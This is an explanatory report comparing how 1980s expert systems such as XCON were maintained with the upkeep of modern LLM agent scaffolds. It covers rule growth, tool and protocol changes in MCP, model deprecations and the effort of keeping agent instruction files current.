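# Maintenance and brittleness of agent scaffolds, compared with 1980s expert systems

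## How expert systems and tool-using agents are built

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge to a narrow task, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking that the parts on an order fit together. Its builders usually wrote that knowledge as if-then rules, often hundreds or thousands of them. Companies adopted the technique in the 1980s. Many found their systems costly to change, and most of the early commercial ones fell out of use.

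Unlike an expert system, an AI agent of the 2020s is a language model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. People surround the model with instructions, tools and control code, which they must keep working as the tools, tasks and model change. Whether this maintenance will turn out as it did for expert systems depends on how similar the two kinds of program are.

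### A rule-based system in miniature

Davis and King's *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, first published in 1977, divides a rule-based system into three components: a set of rules, a store of facts (the working memory) and an interpreter, or inference engine, that applies the rules to the facts.

A hypothetical system that advises on a household boiler has three facts about today's case in its working memory: the room is cold, the boiler is on, and the pressure gauge reads 0.4 bar. Its rule base contains three rules.

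- Rule 1: IF the boiler is on AND the pressure is below 1 bar, THEN record that the system is short of water.
- Rule 2: IF the system is short of water, THEN advise topping it up.
- Rule 3: IF the room is cold AND the boiler is on, THEN advise checking the thermostat.

The inference engine compares the IF part of every rule with working memory. Rules 1 and 3 both match, but the engine fires only one rule at a time. Choosing between them is called conflict resolution, and the simplest policy is to take the first match on the list. Rule 1 therefore fires and adds a new fact, "short of water". The engine then starts again from the top, ignoring any rule that has already fired on the same facts. Rule 2 now matches because of the new fact, so it fires next, and rule 3 fires last.

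Rule 1 triggered rule 2 indirectly, by recording a fact that was enough to set it off. Davis and King treat this indirectness as perhaps the most fundamental trait of such systems. It was a large part of their appeal, because a programmer could add or delete a rule without editing other rules to add or remove references to it. They call a program highly modular if someone can change any unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". But they also saw that indirectness has a drawback, since even for simple tasks, a person reading through the rules may not be able to tell what the whole system will do.

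The boiler system ran from facts to advice, which is called forward chaining. An engine can also use backward chaining, which starts from the goal. To find out what to advise, it checks rule 2, which depends on whether the system is short of water. Rule 1 determines that from the gauge reading, so the engine prompts the householder for it.

A Stanford University group began MYCIN in the early 1970s. The system reasoned mostly backward, questioning a physician about a patient with an infection and then recommending a diagnosis and drugs. It made excellent decisions in studies, but its builders write in *Major Lessons from This Work* that they never ran their planned trial on hospital wards, and they retired its infection rules in 1978.

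XCON, or R1, took a customer's order for a Digital Equipment Corporation VAX computer, added any missing components, and drew diagrams showing technicians where each part went. It had 772 rules in June 1980, according to *R1*, a paper by its designer, McDermott.

The knowledge engineer's job was to get these rules from the experts. MYCIN's builders found it "totally useless" to ask physicians for everything they knew. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* describes how they instead discussed difficult cases with the physicians, pressed them to justify each decision, and wrote down one inference at a time. Most MYCIN rules gave only partial support to a conclusion, expressed as a number called a certainty factor, so the engine tried every rule that bore on a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first match. This meant the physicians did not have to worry about the order of the rules.

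McDermott's method was similar. He took five or six days of tutoring and read two manuals several times. He then built a first version and showed its output to people who configured VAX machines for a living. When they spotted a mistake, he looked for the rule that caused it, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed the rule or split it in two.

### One step of an agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a similar cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software around the model assembles one long text from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the agent's permissions and current folder, any earlier conversation, and finally the request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, in this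 case a command that prints the README.

The model can only emit text, so the surrounding software runs the command, appends the output to the long text, and sends it all back to the model. The text now includes the file's contents. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

Everything has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle in one call. A single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

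The scaffold is all the software and text around the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) calls this the harness and lists six functions: presenting observations, assembling the context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking or restraining what the agent does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) uses "harness" only for the software that runs the loop, and "scaffold" for the tools and memory modules on top of it. The distinction matters little for maintenance, because both parts have to be maintained, so this report calls all of it the scaffold.

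A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web search or a database query. The model receives only a description of each tool, consisting of a name, a sentence or two of text and a list of parameters. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of application and service. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

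The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, but it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The standard has spread very quickly. When the current version was released on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits.

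Both kinds of system can leave a trace, a step-by-step record of one run. For the boiler, the trace would list rules 1, 2 and 3 in order, with the facts after each rule fired. For an agent, it lists model outputs, tool calls and results. The trace is lost unless someone saves it. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, examined a run in which a coding agent made 50 tool calls, and the output of 49 of them existed only in a transcript that disappeared with the session.

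### The parts side by side

| Job | Expert system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the know-how | Rule | Instruction, or tool with its description |
| Holding the current case | Working memory | Context window |
| Choosing the next step | Inference engine | Language model |
| Carrying out the step | Inference engine | Scaffold |
| Writing and repairing the parts | Knowledge engineer | Scaffold developer |
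| Recording a run | Trace of rules fired | Trace of model outputs and tool calls |

The loop is not new, and Reid and colleagues count rule-based automation among the systems that have one. An expert system's working memory also resembles an agent's context window. Davis and King point out that every rule has access to all of working memory, and that the system keeps no separate record of its progress, so facts and control signals are kept in the same store. An agent's instructions, tool descriptions and tool results are likewise kept in one text, and anything the scaffold puts there can affect the model's next choice.

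The two kinds of system differ most in the row on choosing the next step. An inference engine applies rules literally, while a model interprets text. Suppose the householder reports that "the needle is in the red" and gives no figure in bar. Rule 1 does not match and rule 2 lacks the fact it needs, so the only advice is to check the thermostat. A current language model given the same three rules as written instructions would very likely recommend topping up the water.

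A model may have to interpret a tool definition that contradicts itself. One sample tool in Bolin's article, from an MCP server for weather, is named "get-forecast" and requires a latitude and a longitude, but its description is "Get weather alerts for a US state". This is only an illustration in a blog post, and a capable model would probably manage, but whether it calls the tool when a user asks about storm warnings in Ohio depends on how it resolves the conflict. An inference engine would have no conflict to resolve, because it only checks whether symbols match.

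This tolerance comes with less predictability. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in prompt wording among the known weaknesses of language models. Devarajan and colleagues say that a model may interpret a written procedure differently each time it reads it, and they recommend moving anything with a single right answer into code. A tool's code is as literal as any rule, but the model decides whether to call the tool by interpreting a description of it.

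Davis and King note that because rules follow a strict format, a program can search a rule base for rules that contradict each other or make others redundant. No comparable search exists for a page of instructions in English. A search for the word "refund" can miss sentences that change how the model handles refunds. The practical way to see what an edit changes is to run a regression test, in which the agent repeats earlier tasks and the developer compares the results.

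### How upkeep could compound with size

Suppose the boiler firm adds a fourth rule: IF the system is short of water AND the floor under the boiler is wet, THEN advise switching the boiler off. The rule takes a minute to type, but when a boiler leaks, rule 2 still fires, so the householder gets advice both to top up the water and to switch the boiler off. Whoever writes rule 4 therefore has to check rule 2, and perhaps other rules.

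The claim worth testing is that this kind of work grows faster than the system does. A simple formula makes the claim precise:

W = r·N·(a + b·k)

W is the work of upkeep per year. N is the number of parts (rules, tools or instructions), and r is the change rate, the share of parts edited in a year, so r·N is the number of edits per year. Each edit takes an amount of work a, plus b for each of the k other parts that the editor has to check it against.

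The table gives the hours of work per year if half the parts change each year, an edit takes two hours, and each check takes six minutes (r = 0.5, a = 2, b = 0.1). In the first case, every edit requires ten checks, whatever the size of the system. In the second, every edit requires checks against a tenth of all the parts.

| Parts (N) | Edits a year | Hours if k stays at 10 | Hours if k is N/10 |
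|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 400 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

If k stays fixed, eight times as many parts take eight times the work, which one person can still do. If k grows in proportion to N, the work grows almost twenty-seven times. In that case k = c·N, where c is a constant share, so W = r·a·N + r·b·c·N², and the squared term dominates as N grows. Checking then takes a third of the hours at 100 parts and four fifths at 800. A team that estimated its future upkeep from a prototype would therefore be quite right if k stayed fixed but badly wrong if k grew, and it could not tell from the prototype alone which case applied.

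The formula is meant to show that the argument depends on k, and it is not a measured law. Its numbers are invented, real edits vary enormously in how much work they take, and the fraction people check won't be exactly a tenth.

For expert systems, the limited evidence on whether k grows with N is mixed. Davis and King give the governing principle as "any rule can fire at any time", so anyone who writes a rule has to consider how every other rule might respond, and k would grow with N. McDermott's figures for R1 suggest a much smaller k. Among the 666 rules that did more than produce output, on average only three others could fire immediately before any given rule and three immediately after, which would put k at about six. That is probably too low, since a fact can stay in working memory and trigger a rule much later in the run, and R1 fired more than a thousand rules on a typical order.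 Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, also mention that fixing a reported problem in R1 could mean redesigning a set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones.

For agents, the concern is that tools share a context window. If a scaffold sends every tool description with every request, the model has all of them in its context whenever it chooses a tool. Devarajan and colleagues found that the descriptions alone reached about 95,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at roughly 1,150 tools. Above 64 tools, their scaffold stops listing each one and gives the model two general-purpose tools for looking up the rest. The MCP specification warns of a more basic conflict, in which two servers each offer a tool called "search". None of these sources measures k. Most pairs of tools in a large collection presumably don't interact, and a developer who knew which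 pairs did could check only those.

Developers also have less control over the change rate than knowledge engineers did, because an MCP server may alter its set of tools over time. The formula has no term for replacing the component that does the choosing. Digital rewrote the language underneath R1 because it was too slow, and according to Bobrow and colleagues, the developers kept debugging their rules in the old version and transferring them to the new one. The rules kept their meaning, whereas a new language model may interpret every instruction in a scaffold slightly differently from the day it goes in, so replacing the model is closer to editing all N parts at once.

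## What it cost to keep XCON's rules up to date

In April 1980, a few months after Digital's factories began using R1, a program for configuring computers, McDermott concluded from building it that in a system made of rules, "the job of refining and extending the system's knowledge is quite easy". Seven years later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the program, which Digital had renamed XCON, had 6,200 rules and was becoming harder and harder to change.

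McDermott had good reasons for his optimism. The boiler system described earlier takes the first matching rule on its list. OPS, the language of R1's rules, instead chooses a rule that matches everything another rule matches and something more, on the assumption that it is more specialized. Suppose one rule puts the next circuit board into any frame with enough free slots. A multiplexer board also needs panel space in the cabinet, so a knowledge engineer can write a second rule with the same conditions plus one more, that the board is a multiplexer. This rule checks the panel before doing anything else. It takes precedence whenever it applies, so nobody has to change the old one.

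In practice, too, R1's developers were able to make two additions with almost no change to the existing rules. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes a factory manager's complaint that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. The complaint came as a shock because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But about a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it couldn't build those orders from R1's diagrams. The developers made R1 configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out any component that depended on a missing one. This took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. The factory then wanted R1 to follow special guidelines for customers who bought many nearly identical systems, which took about 100 more rules.

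### From 250 rules to 6,200

Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, based on a talk at a 1983 conference, gives an insider's account of the growth. R1 had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980, about 1,000 when the company's own group took over its maintenance roughly a year later, and 2,500 as of the 1984 article. McDermott provides further counts for the early period. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by Bachant and McDermott, gives figures for 1982 and 1983.

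| Date | Rules, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, first demonstration | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981, Digital's group takes over | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1984 article, from a 1983 talk | 2,500 | Polit |
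| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The rule counts are not entirely consistent. Polit's figure of 2,500 is probably somewhat older than its publication date suggests. The 772 rules given earlier for June 1980 were presumably in the original program, which existed alongside the rewritten one for a while.

In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a new version of OPS. They could have translated the rules mechanically in a few weeks, but they chose to rethink them, which took about four person-months, compared with three for the first prototype. They removed around 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished, because R1 did not need those tests. They dropped another 50 that looked up component data in a way the new language made unnecessary. About 150 more went because they were redundant, because one general rule could replace several, or because there was a simpler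 way of doing the job. After adding some 50 new rules, the team had a program of about 500 rules that could do more than the old one.

So roughly a fifth of the original rules existed only because builders had added knowledge piecemeal, which McDermott had not expected. He concluded that they had to work this way, but that it was likely to leave a rule base "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. He also expected R1 to need more than one such rewrite.

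This is compatible with his view that the rules were easy to extend, and may even follow from it. An engineer who can add an exception without looking at the rule it overrides has few chances to notice that the last four exceptions could have been one general rule.

Between June and December 1980, the developers added about 350 rules to R1, mostly to extend what it could do. Of these, 250 were for the second pass on incomplete orders, the special customer guidelines, and a new ability to plan where cabinets would stand in a room. The other 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing.

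After that, Digital extended the program to more of its computers. By November 1983, according to KubeDojo, it could configure every system Digital sold in significant volume. McDermott had warned that the older PDP-11 line would be harder than the VAX, because it had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. Much of the increase from 850 rules to 3,300 therefore probably came from covering more kinds of computer.

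### About twelve rules a day

According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's rules changed each year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 3,100 a year, or 12 per working day in a 260-day working year. At the time, the system had been in use for seven years and performed satisfactorily.

It is unclear exactly what the 3,100 includes. If someone edited the same rule five times in a year, it presumably counts once, so there may have been more than 3,100 edits. A small correction to one condition may count as much as a new rule.

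XCON's rule base grew by about 840 rules a year between December 1980 and November 1983, and by about 800 a year from then until 1987. If growth continued at that pace, it accounts for only about a quarter of the 3,100 yearly changes. The rest must have revised or replaced rules that Digital already had.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) gives a slightly different version of the change rate. It cites a 1988 publication by Bachant for Digital's estimate that 40–50% of R1's *product knowledge* changed each year. Bachant also co-wrote the 1987 paper, so both figures may well come from the same internal estimate.

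The difference in wording matters because R1 kept its descriptions of components in a database outside the rules. For a new disk drive, someone might only have to enter details such as its size, voltage and number of ports. R1 had about 5,500 of these descriptions by late 1983, according to KubeDojo. If "product knowledge" includes the database, fewer than half the rules may have changed each year, with the database changing faster. Even at 40%, about 2,500 rules would have changed each year, or just under ten per working day.

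### The people who did the work

McDermott estimated that getting R1 ready for regular use took less than one person-year. Digital then set up a group of 12 to look after it: a manager, five people to maintain and develop the rules, three to collect component data, and three to organize how information reached the program and its users. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the group also had to extend R1 to other computers. But the gap was large even at the start, when the program had fewer than 1,000 rules.

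From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders that R1 processed. One engineer investigated each report and found that the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order as typed in, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Assuming one report per order and one cause per report, each class would account for about 8% of orders, so the rules would be at fault in about 16% and the component data in another 8%. The (roughly) 16% left would involve no fault in R1, but the engineer still had to investigate those reports.

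On these assumptions R1 got about three quarters of its orders right. This was roughly what McDermott had promised for September 1979. But after the formal tests that autumn, people at Digital had expected R1 to reach at least 90% before long, and the results disturbed many of them. McDermott thought some of R1's supporters were wrong to regard it as a program, which can be finished, rather than as an expert, who never stops developing.

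Some of the work had little to do with correcting rules. During 1980 orders became more complex, R1 began processing incomplete orders twice, and in August Digital moved R1 to a machine on which it ran three times slower. The average processor time per order rose from two and a half minutes to about fifteen. Digital wanted it under two minutes, which led to the faster version of the rule language mentioned earlier.

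Most of the maintainers were engineers with no background in AI, and Polit writes that none of them knew the language. They needed about a year, and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon University, where McDermott had built R1, before they could manage on their own. McDermott says that each of them took about three months to become proficient in the new version of OPS. Some of the remaining time went on hiring, which lasted until December 1980, but the maintainers also seem to have spent longer learning what the several hundred existing rules did, and why, than learning the language.

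Digital then had to train another group of people to maintain a second expert system, XSEL, because the XCON maintainers had no time for it. XSEL helped sales representatives put together an order before passing it to XCON. To avoid repeating the process a third time, Digital set up a formal training programme that took about a year per person. Trainees took a 14-week introductory course, then spent nine months as apprentices building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's own AI groups. The programme was meant to produce people who could support existing systems, rather than researchers.

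Polit judged that maintenance "probably represents the largest cost" of an expert system. He was describing how people build such systems in general, and he gives no dollar figures for XCON. He also counts extending a system and adding new knowledge as maintenance, along with keeping it running. By that definition, almost all the work on XCON after 1980 was maintenance, so his judgement is very plausible, but it doesn't show that correcting and untangling old rules was expensive in itself.

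### What Digital got in return

Before XCON, employees called technical editors checked each order and worked out how to assemble it, and they had become a bottleneck. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs.

In a formal test in October and November 1979, six experts examined R1's output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. If all six took part throughout, the test took nearly 350 hours of expert time. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a level of detail that human configurers never worked out. They thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses. By the time of Polit's article, XCON was configuring the orders for every VAX-11 system that Digital manufactured in the United States and for some other machines.

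The figures for later results are second-hand. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and an estimated saving of $25 million a year. Over seven years, that averages about 11,000 orders a year, so even at this accuracy people would have had roughly 200 to 600 wrong configurations to find and trace each year. Still, accuracy had risen considerably from about 75% in 1980, while XCON had come to handle a much wider range of computers.

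It's unclear whether the $25 million saving is before or after the cost of maintenance. Even if it is before, XCON could have been very expensive to maintain and still have been worth it. In a hypothetical case where the group grew to ten times its original size and each of its 120 members cost Digital $100,000 a year, the bill would be $12 million, less than half of the saving. A company with fewer orders to process would have saved much less but needed the same maintenance work.

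### New products or tangled rules

XCON's upkeep could have been heavy because a lot needed changing or because each change was difficult. These are separate terms in the upkeep formula: the change rate, r, and the work per edit, a + b·k. A better way of writing rules might reduce the work per edit, but not the change rate if the changes came from outside the system.

Most of the changes to XCON's rules seem to have come from outside. Polit describes continual updates to accommodate new options in Digital's products. Wright and colleagues, who built a configuration system for telephone equipment at AT&T in a quite different kind of language, found that some of their products changed almost as fast as R1's reported 40–50% a year. They add that knowledge engineers were troubled most by having no control over the timing, because a configuration program is of little use if it can't handle a product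 that is already on sale. Digital's situation was presumably similar, since any program that configured its computers, in whatever language, would have needed new information each time the company brought out a new disk drive or cabinet.

According to KubeDojo's summary of the 1984 retrospective, wrong or missing rules could become rare after tens of thousands of orders, but missing component descriptions and product changes remained a problem.

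Some evidence suggests that the rule base itself also made maintenance harder. The redundant rules that McDermott's team removed in 1980 had nothing to do with new products. In 1987 Soloway and colleagues were assessing XCON-in-RIME, a successor that Digital was writing in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Digital probably wouldn't have done this if it had thought the pace of new products was its only problem.

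But neither of these shows how much harder the rules made each change. McDermott does not report whether editing became quicker after the 1980 rewrite, and since he changed the language at the same time, it would be hard to tell which had helped. The growing difficulty that Soloway and colleagues describe could also have come from the task. By the mid-1980s XCON covered far more computers than in 1980, and according to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, which would be a problem in any notation.

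XCON is good evidence that a useful system can need a very large number of changes, but much weaker evidence that the work per change rises with the number of rules. Testing the second claim would require knowing how many hours Digital spent per changed rule each year. The steady growth of around 800 rules a year shows that the company kept up, but not how many people were doing the work by 1987.

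### How XCON's use ended

The 1987 paper describes a program that still worked well but was hard to change. It is a better guide than the Middlesex page, since it dates from the time and had an author from Digital. The Middlesex page mentions "expensive rewriting" to restore the system's operation, which makes it sound as though XCON had broken down. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, written two years after the 1987 paper by members of Digital's expert-system team, looks back on a decade of building configuration programs. In 1993 Wright and colleagues described the difficulties of maintaining R1 largely in the past tense, though this is slim evidence that Digital had stopped using it.

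None of this gives a date for XCON's last order or a reason for its retirement. The cost of upkeep may have played a part, but so may changes in Digital's products or business. The 1987 paper does show that when the old rules became too hard to change, Digital wrote a successor that was also built from rules.

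## What it takes to keep an agent scaffold working as models and tools change

XCON's maintainers worked for the same company as the engineers whose new products made updates necessary. An agent's developer usually depends on outsiders to run the services behind its tools, publish the protocol connecting them, and supply the model. Any of these outsiders can break the agent, or make it slightly worse, even if the developer changes nothing.

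Sculley, Holt and colleagues described an earlier form of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). "Technical debt" is programmers' term for the later work that a quick solution creates. The paper argued that the learned model is a small part of a working system, that the surrounding code and data account for much of the upkeep, and that changing any one input can change how the rest behaves.

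### The services behind the tools

A small change to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel list. The ticket tool's description said that the departure point could be a name or a station code. The agent called the tool directly, got the trains between the two cities and earned a perfect score. After a new version of the description added that a second tool could supply the station code, the agent looked up a code for each city, searched only between those two stations and scored 5 out of 10. The ticket tool still accepted names and the new calls were valid, so an error log would probably have recorded no errors.

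A renamed parameter is likely to cause less trouble. It would break a conventional program, but an agent receives the current tool description from the server, so the model can use the new name. In the same experiments, invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not rise significantly as the tools changed, while errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by roughly 35%. The old name remains a problem wherever a developer has copied it. For example, control code that calls the tool without going through the model will still fail.

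The change to the ticket tool was artificial. Old versions of MCP servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds, imitating the kinds of change they had seen in real ones. They then ran 12 models on 201 tasks, and another model scored the results out of 10. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 on the original tools to 6.24 after five rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing tools made little difference.

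Liu and colleagues also tested 50 real historical server versions on 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on the old versions and 7.56 on the current ones, which they take to confirm that real changes do the same harm. But an agent whose servers were updated from the old versions to the current ones would have improved. If the tasks were designed around the current tools, which seems likely, the test mainly shows that agents do worse when tasks and tools don't match.

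There is better evidence that real tools change a lot. In the published histories of 515 MCP servers, covering 9,273 versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. Liu and colleagues also checked a separate set of remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute most of the decline to compatibility problems, though some owners may have lost interest. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned.

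The public MCP registry gives developers little help in tracking such changes. It lists servers and their versions but not tool definitions, so the change to the ticket tool would not have shown up in it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had changed "silently", with the description or destination changing while the names stayed the same. Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, many of them presumably harmless. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify anyone who has already installed the server.

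The servers do not seem to be unusually badly written. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an automated code checker on 1,899 of them. It found serious "code smells", patterns that make code hard to maintain, in 66% and serious bugs in 14.4%. These problems were much like those in other open-source software. But the servers changed faster, averaging 5.5 commits (saved sets of changes) a week, against 2.5 for traditional projects. MCP was only about six months old at the time, and young projects tend to change quickly, so the gap may since have narrowed.

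### The protocol between them

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP broke some working servers. Under the previous version, an agent's software opened a session with a server, received a session ID and attached it to every later request. An online shop's server could store a customer's basket under that ID. The new version has no sessions, so a server that relies on the ID can no longer match new items to a customer's basket. In its announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends having a tool create the basket and return a basket ID, which the model then passes as an ordinary argument in later calls.

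The model now has to keep track of an ID that the surrounding software used to handle. The session ID travelled in the background, where the model couldn't lose it, but the basket ID sits in the context window. The model may have to copy it correctly forty tool calls later, perhaps after the scaffold has shortened the history. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than a hidden session because the model can pass the ID from one tool to another. That may well be true with current models, but developers of long-running agents also have to test whether the model still copies the ID correctly late in a run.

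Other changes in the same release are smaller. The error code for a missing resource changes from -32002 to -32602, so a program that checks for the old number will no longer recognize the error, though a developer who knows about the change can fix it in one line. Developers who used the experimental feature for long-running tasks must move to a redesigned version. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and servers that depend on sessions or long-running workflows to need a broader migration.

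Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts this version as the protocol's fifth release, or one every five months since November 2024. Developers had ten weeks to test the release candidate before the final version came out. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol previously had no formal policy on removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. The new policy requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. The protocol's maintainers expect that developers who adopt this version will not have to rewrite their connection code for later ones.

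Longer notice also has a drawback, because old and new versions stay in use side by side. In 2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that only 27.9% of client software had adopted a newer connection method, while an older, deprecated one was still widespread. Developers who want their server to work with every client have to support both methods.

The maintainers removed sessions mainly so that operators could spread requests over many machines, which helps operators of large servers most. This is a common pattern in older software. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that housekeeping causes more breaking changes than new features do in the Java and npm package ecosystems. Bug fixes cause the fewest, but they still break programs that depended on the faulty behaviour.

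### The model

The supplier of a model can withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on 17 November 2025 that it would shut down codex-mini-latest, a small coding model, on 12 February 2026. OpenAI's older tool for running commands on the user's own machine worked only with that model, so support for the tool ended too. An agent that relied on both would have failed at its first request to the model after the shutdown. To prevent this, the developer had to connect a different command tool as well as change the model's name in the settings, within three months.

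OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, at least three for specialized variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. Each notice period is reasonable on its own, but shutdowns are frequent. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI shut down 15 models, five of them from its Codex coding line. One of the others, gpt-5.1-chat-latest, was the recommended replacement for a model shut down in February, so developers who followed the recommendation had to switch again after five months.

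OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its first fixed version, which dates from 7 August 2025. In the summer, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers who had tested early had some reason to test again. The company advises running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost before switching. For this regression test, developers have to supply the requests and know what a good answer looks like.

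Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks and tools on an older and a newer model. On the original servers, GPT-5.4 did considerably better than GPT-5.1, averaging 7.23 against 6.28. After five rounds of changes to the tools, GPT-5.4's average fell to 6.24, about the same as GPT-5.1's on the original tools, so in this test the changes cancelled out the whole gain from the better model.

This doesn't show that upgrades are safe. The newer model may have done worse on some of the 201 tasks, which an average wouldn't reveal, and those are the tasks users will complain about. The test also used the same instructions for every model. A scaffold adjusted over a year to one model's behavior may contain workarounds that the next model doesn't need or follows too literally.

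### The end of the Assistants API

OpenAI's Assistants API ran much of an agent on OpenAI's servers. Developers stored a model choice, instructions and tools as an "assistant", kept each conversation as a "thread", and started a "run" to have the assistant work on a thread. The following history comes from OpenAI's notices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI releases a second version and says the first will end that year |
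| 18 December 2024 | Planned end of access to the first version |
| March 2025 | OpenAI releases a successor, the Responses API, and announces plans to retire Assistants in 2026 |
| 26 August 2025 | Formal notice of shutdown in one year |
| 26 August 2026 | Shutdown |

OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* tells developers to replace assistants with stored "prompts", threads with "conversations" and runs with "responses". The migration also moves some work from OpenAI to the developer, whose own code now has to shorten the history, run the loop of tool calls and retry after failures. This increases the number of parts the developer maintains, one of the terms in the upkeep formula. Since the shutdown, the call that retrieved a thread's messages no longer works, so anyone who wants the history needs to have saved a copy.

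On 3 June 2026, almost three months before the Assistants shutdown, OpenAI announced that stored prompts, the replacement for assistants, would end on 30 November. The migration guide still explains how to turn an assistant into a prompt, with a notice just below that prompts are being deprecated too. A developer who had followed the guide in the spring had to move the same instructions again, into the application's own code. OpenAI can't retire text stored there, so this move should last longer.

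OpenAI also set 30 November as the closing date for its Evals platform, where developers could store and run tests of their applications. GPT-5 shuts down 11 days later. Anyone who kept the regression tests for a GPT-5 agent on that platform has to move the tests as well as the agent.

A year's notice is generous, and in most of these cases OpenAI offered a replacement and instructions for moving to it. Even so, developers who moved on time had to do a good deal of work to get their agents working as before.

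### Instructions and frameworks

Developers also make many changes to scaffolds themselves. The easiest to study are changes to instruction files for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files in 1,925 public code repositories. Depending on the coding agent, 59–67% had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between commits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and three days for GitHub Copilot files.

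Many other files are rarely edited. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 1,000 repositories, 40.4% of the files analyzed had only one recorded modification. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no pattern in when or how often developers edited AGENTS.md files.

The edits mostly make the files longer. Two of Chatlatanagulchai's co-workers read 100 commits to existing files and found that 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 deleted some. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey in which developers said they changed such rules mainly to correct the AI's mistakes, usually by adding another prohibition. R1 accumulated redundant rules in much the same way, and finding out how much of a typical instruction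 file is unnecessary would probably take a rewrite like R1's in 1980.

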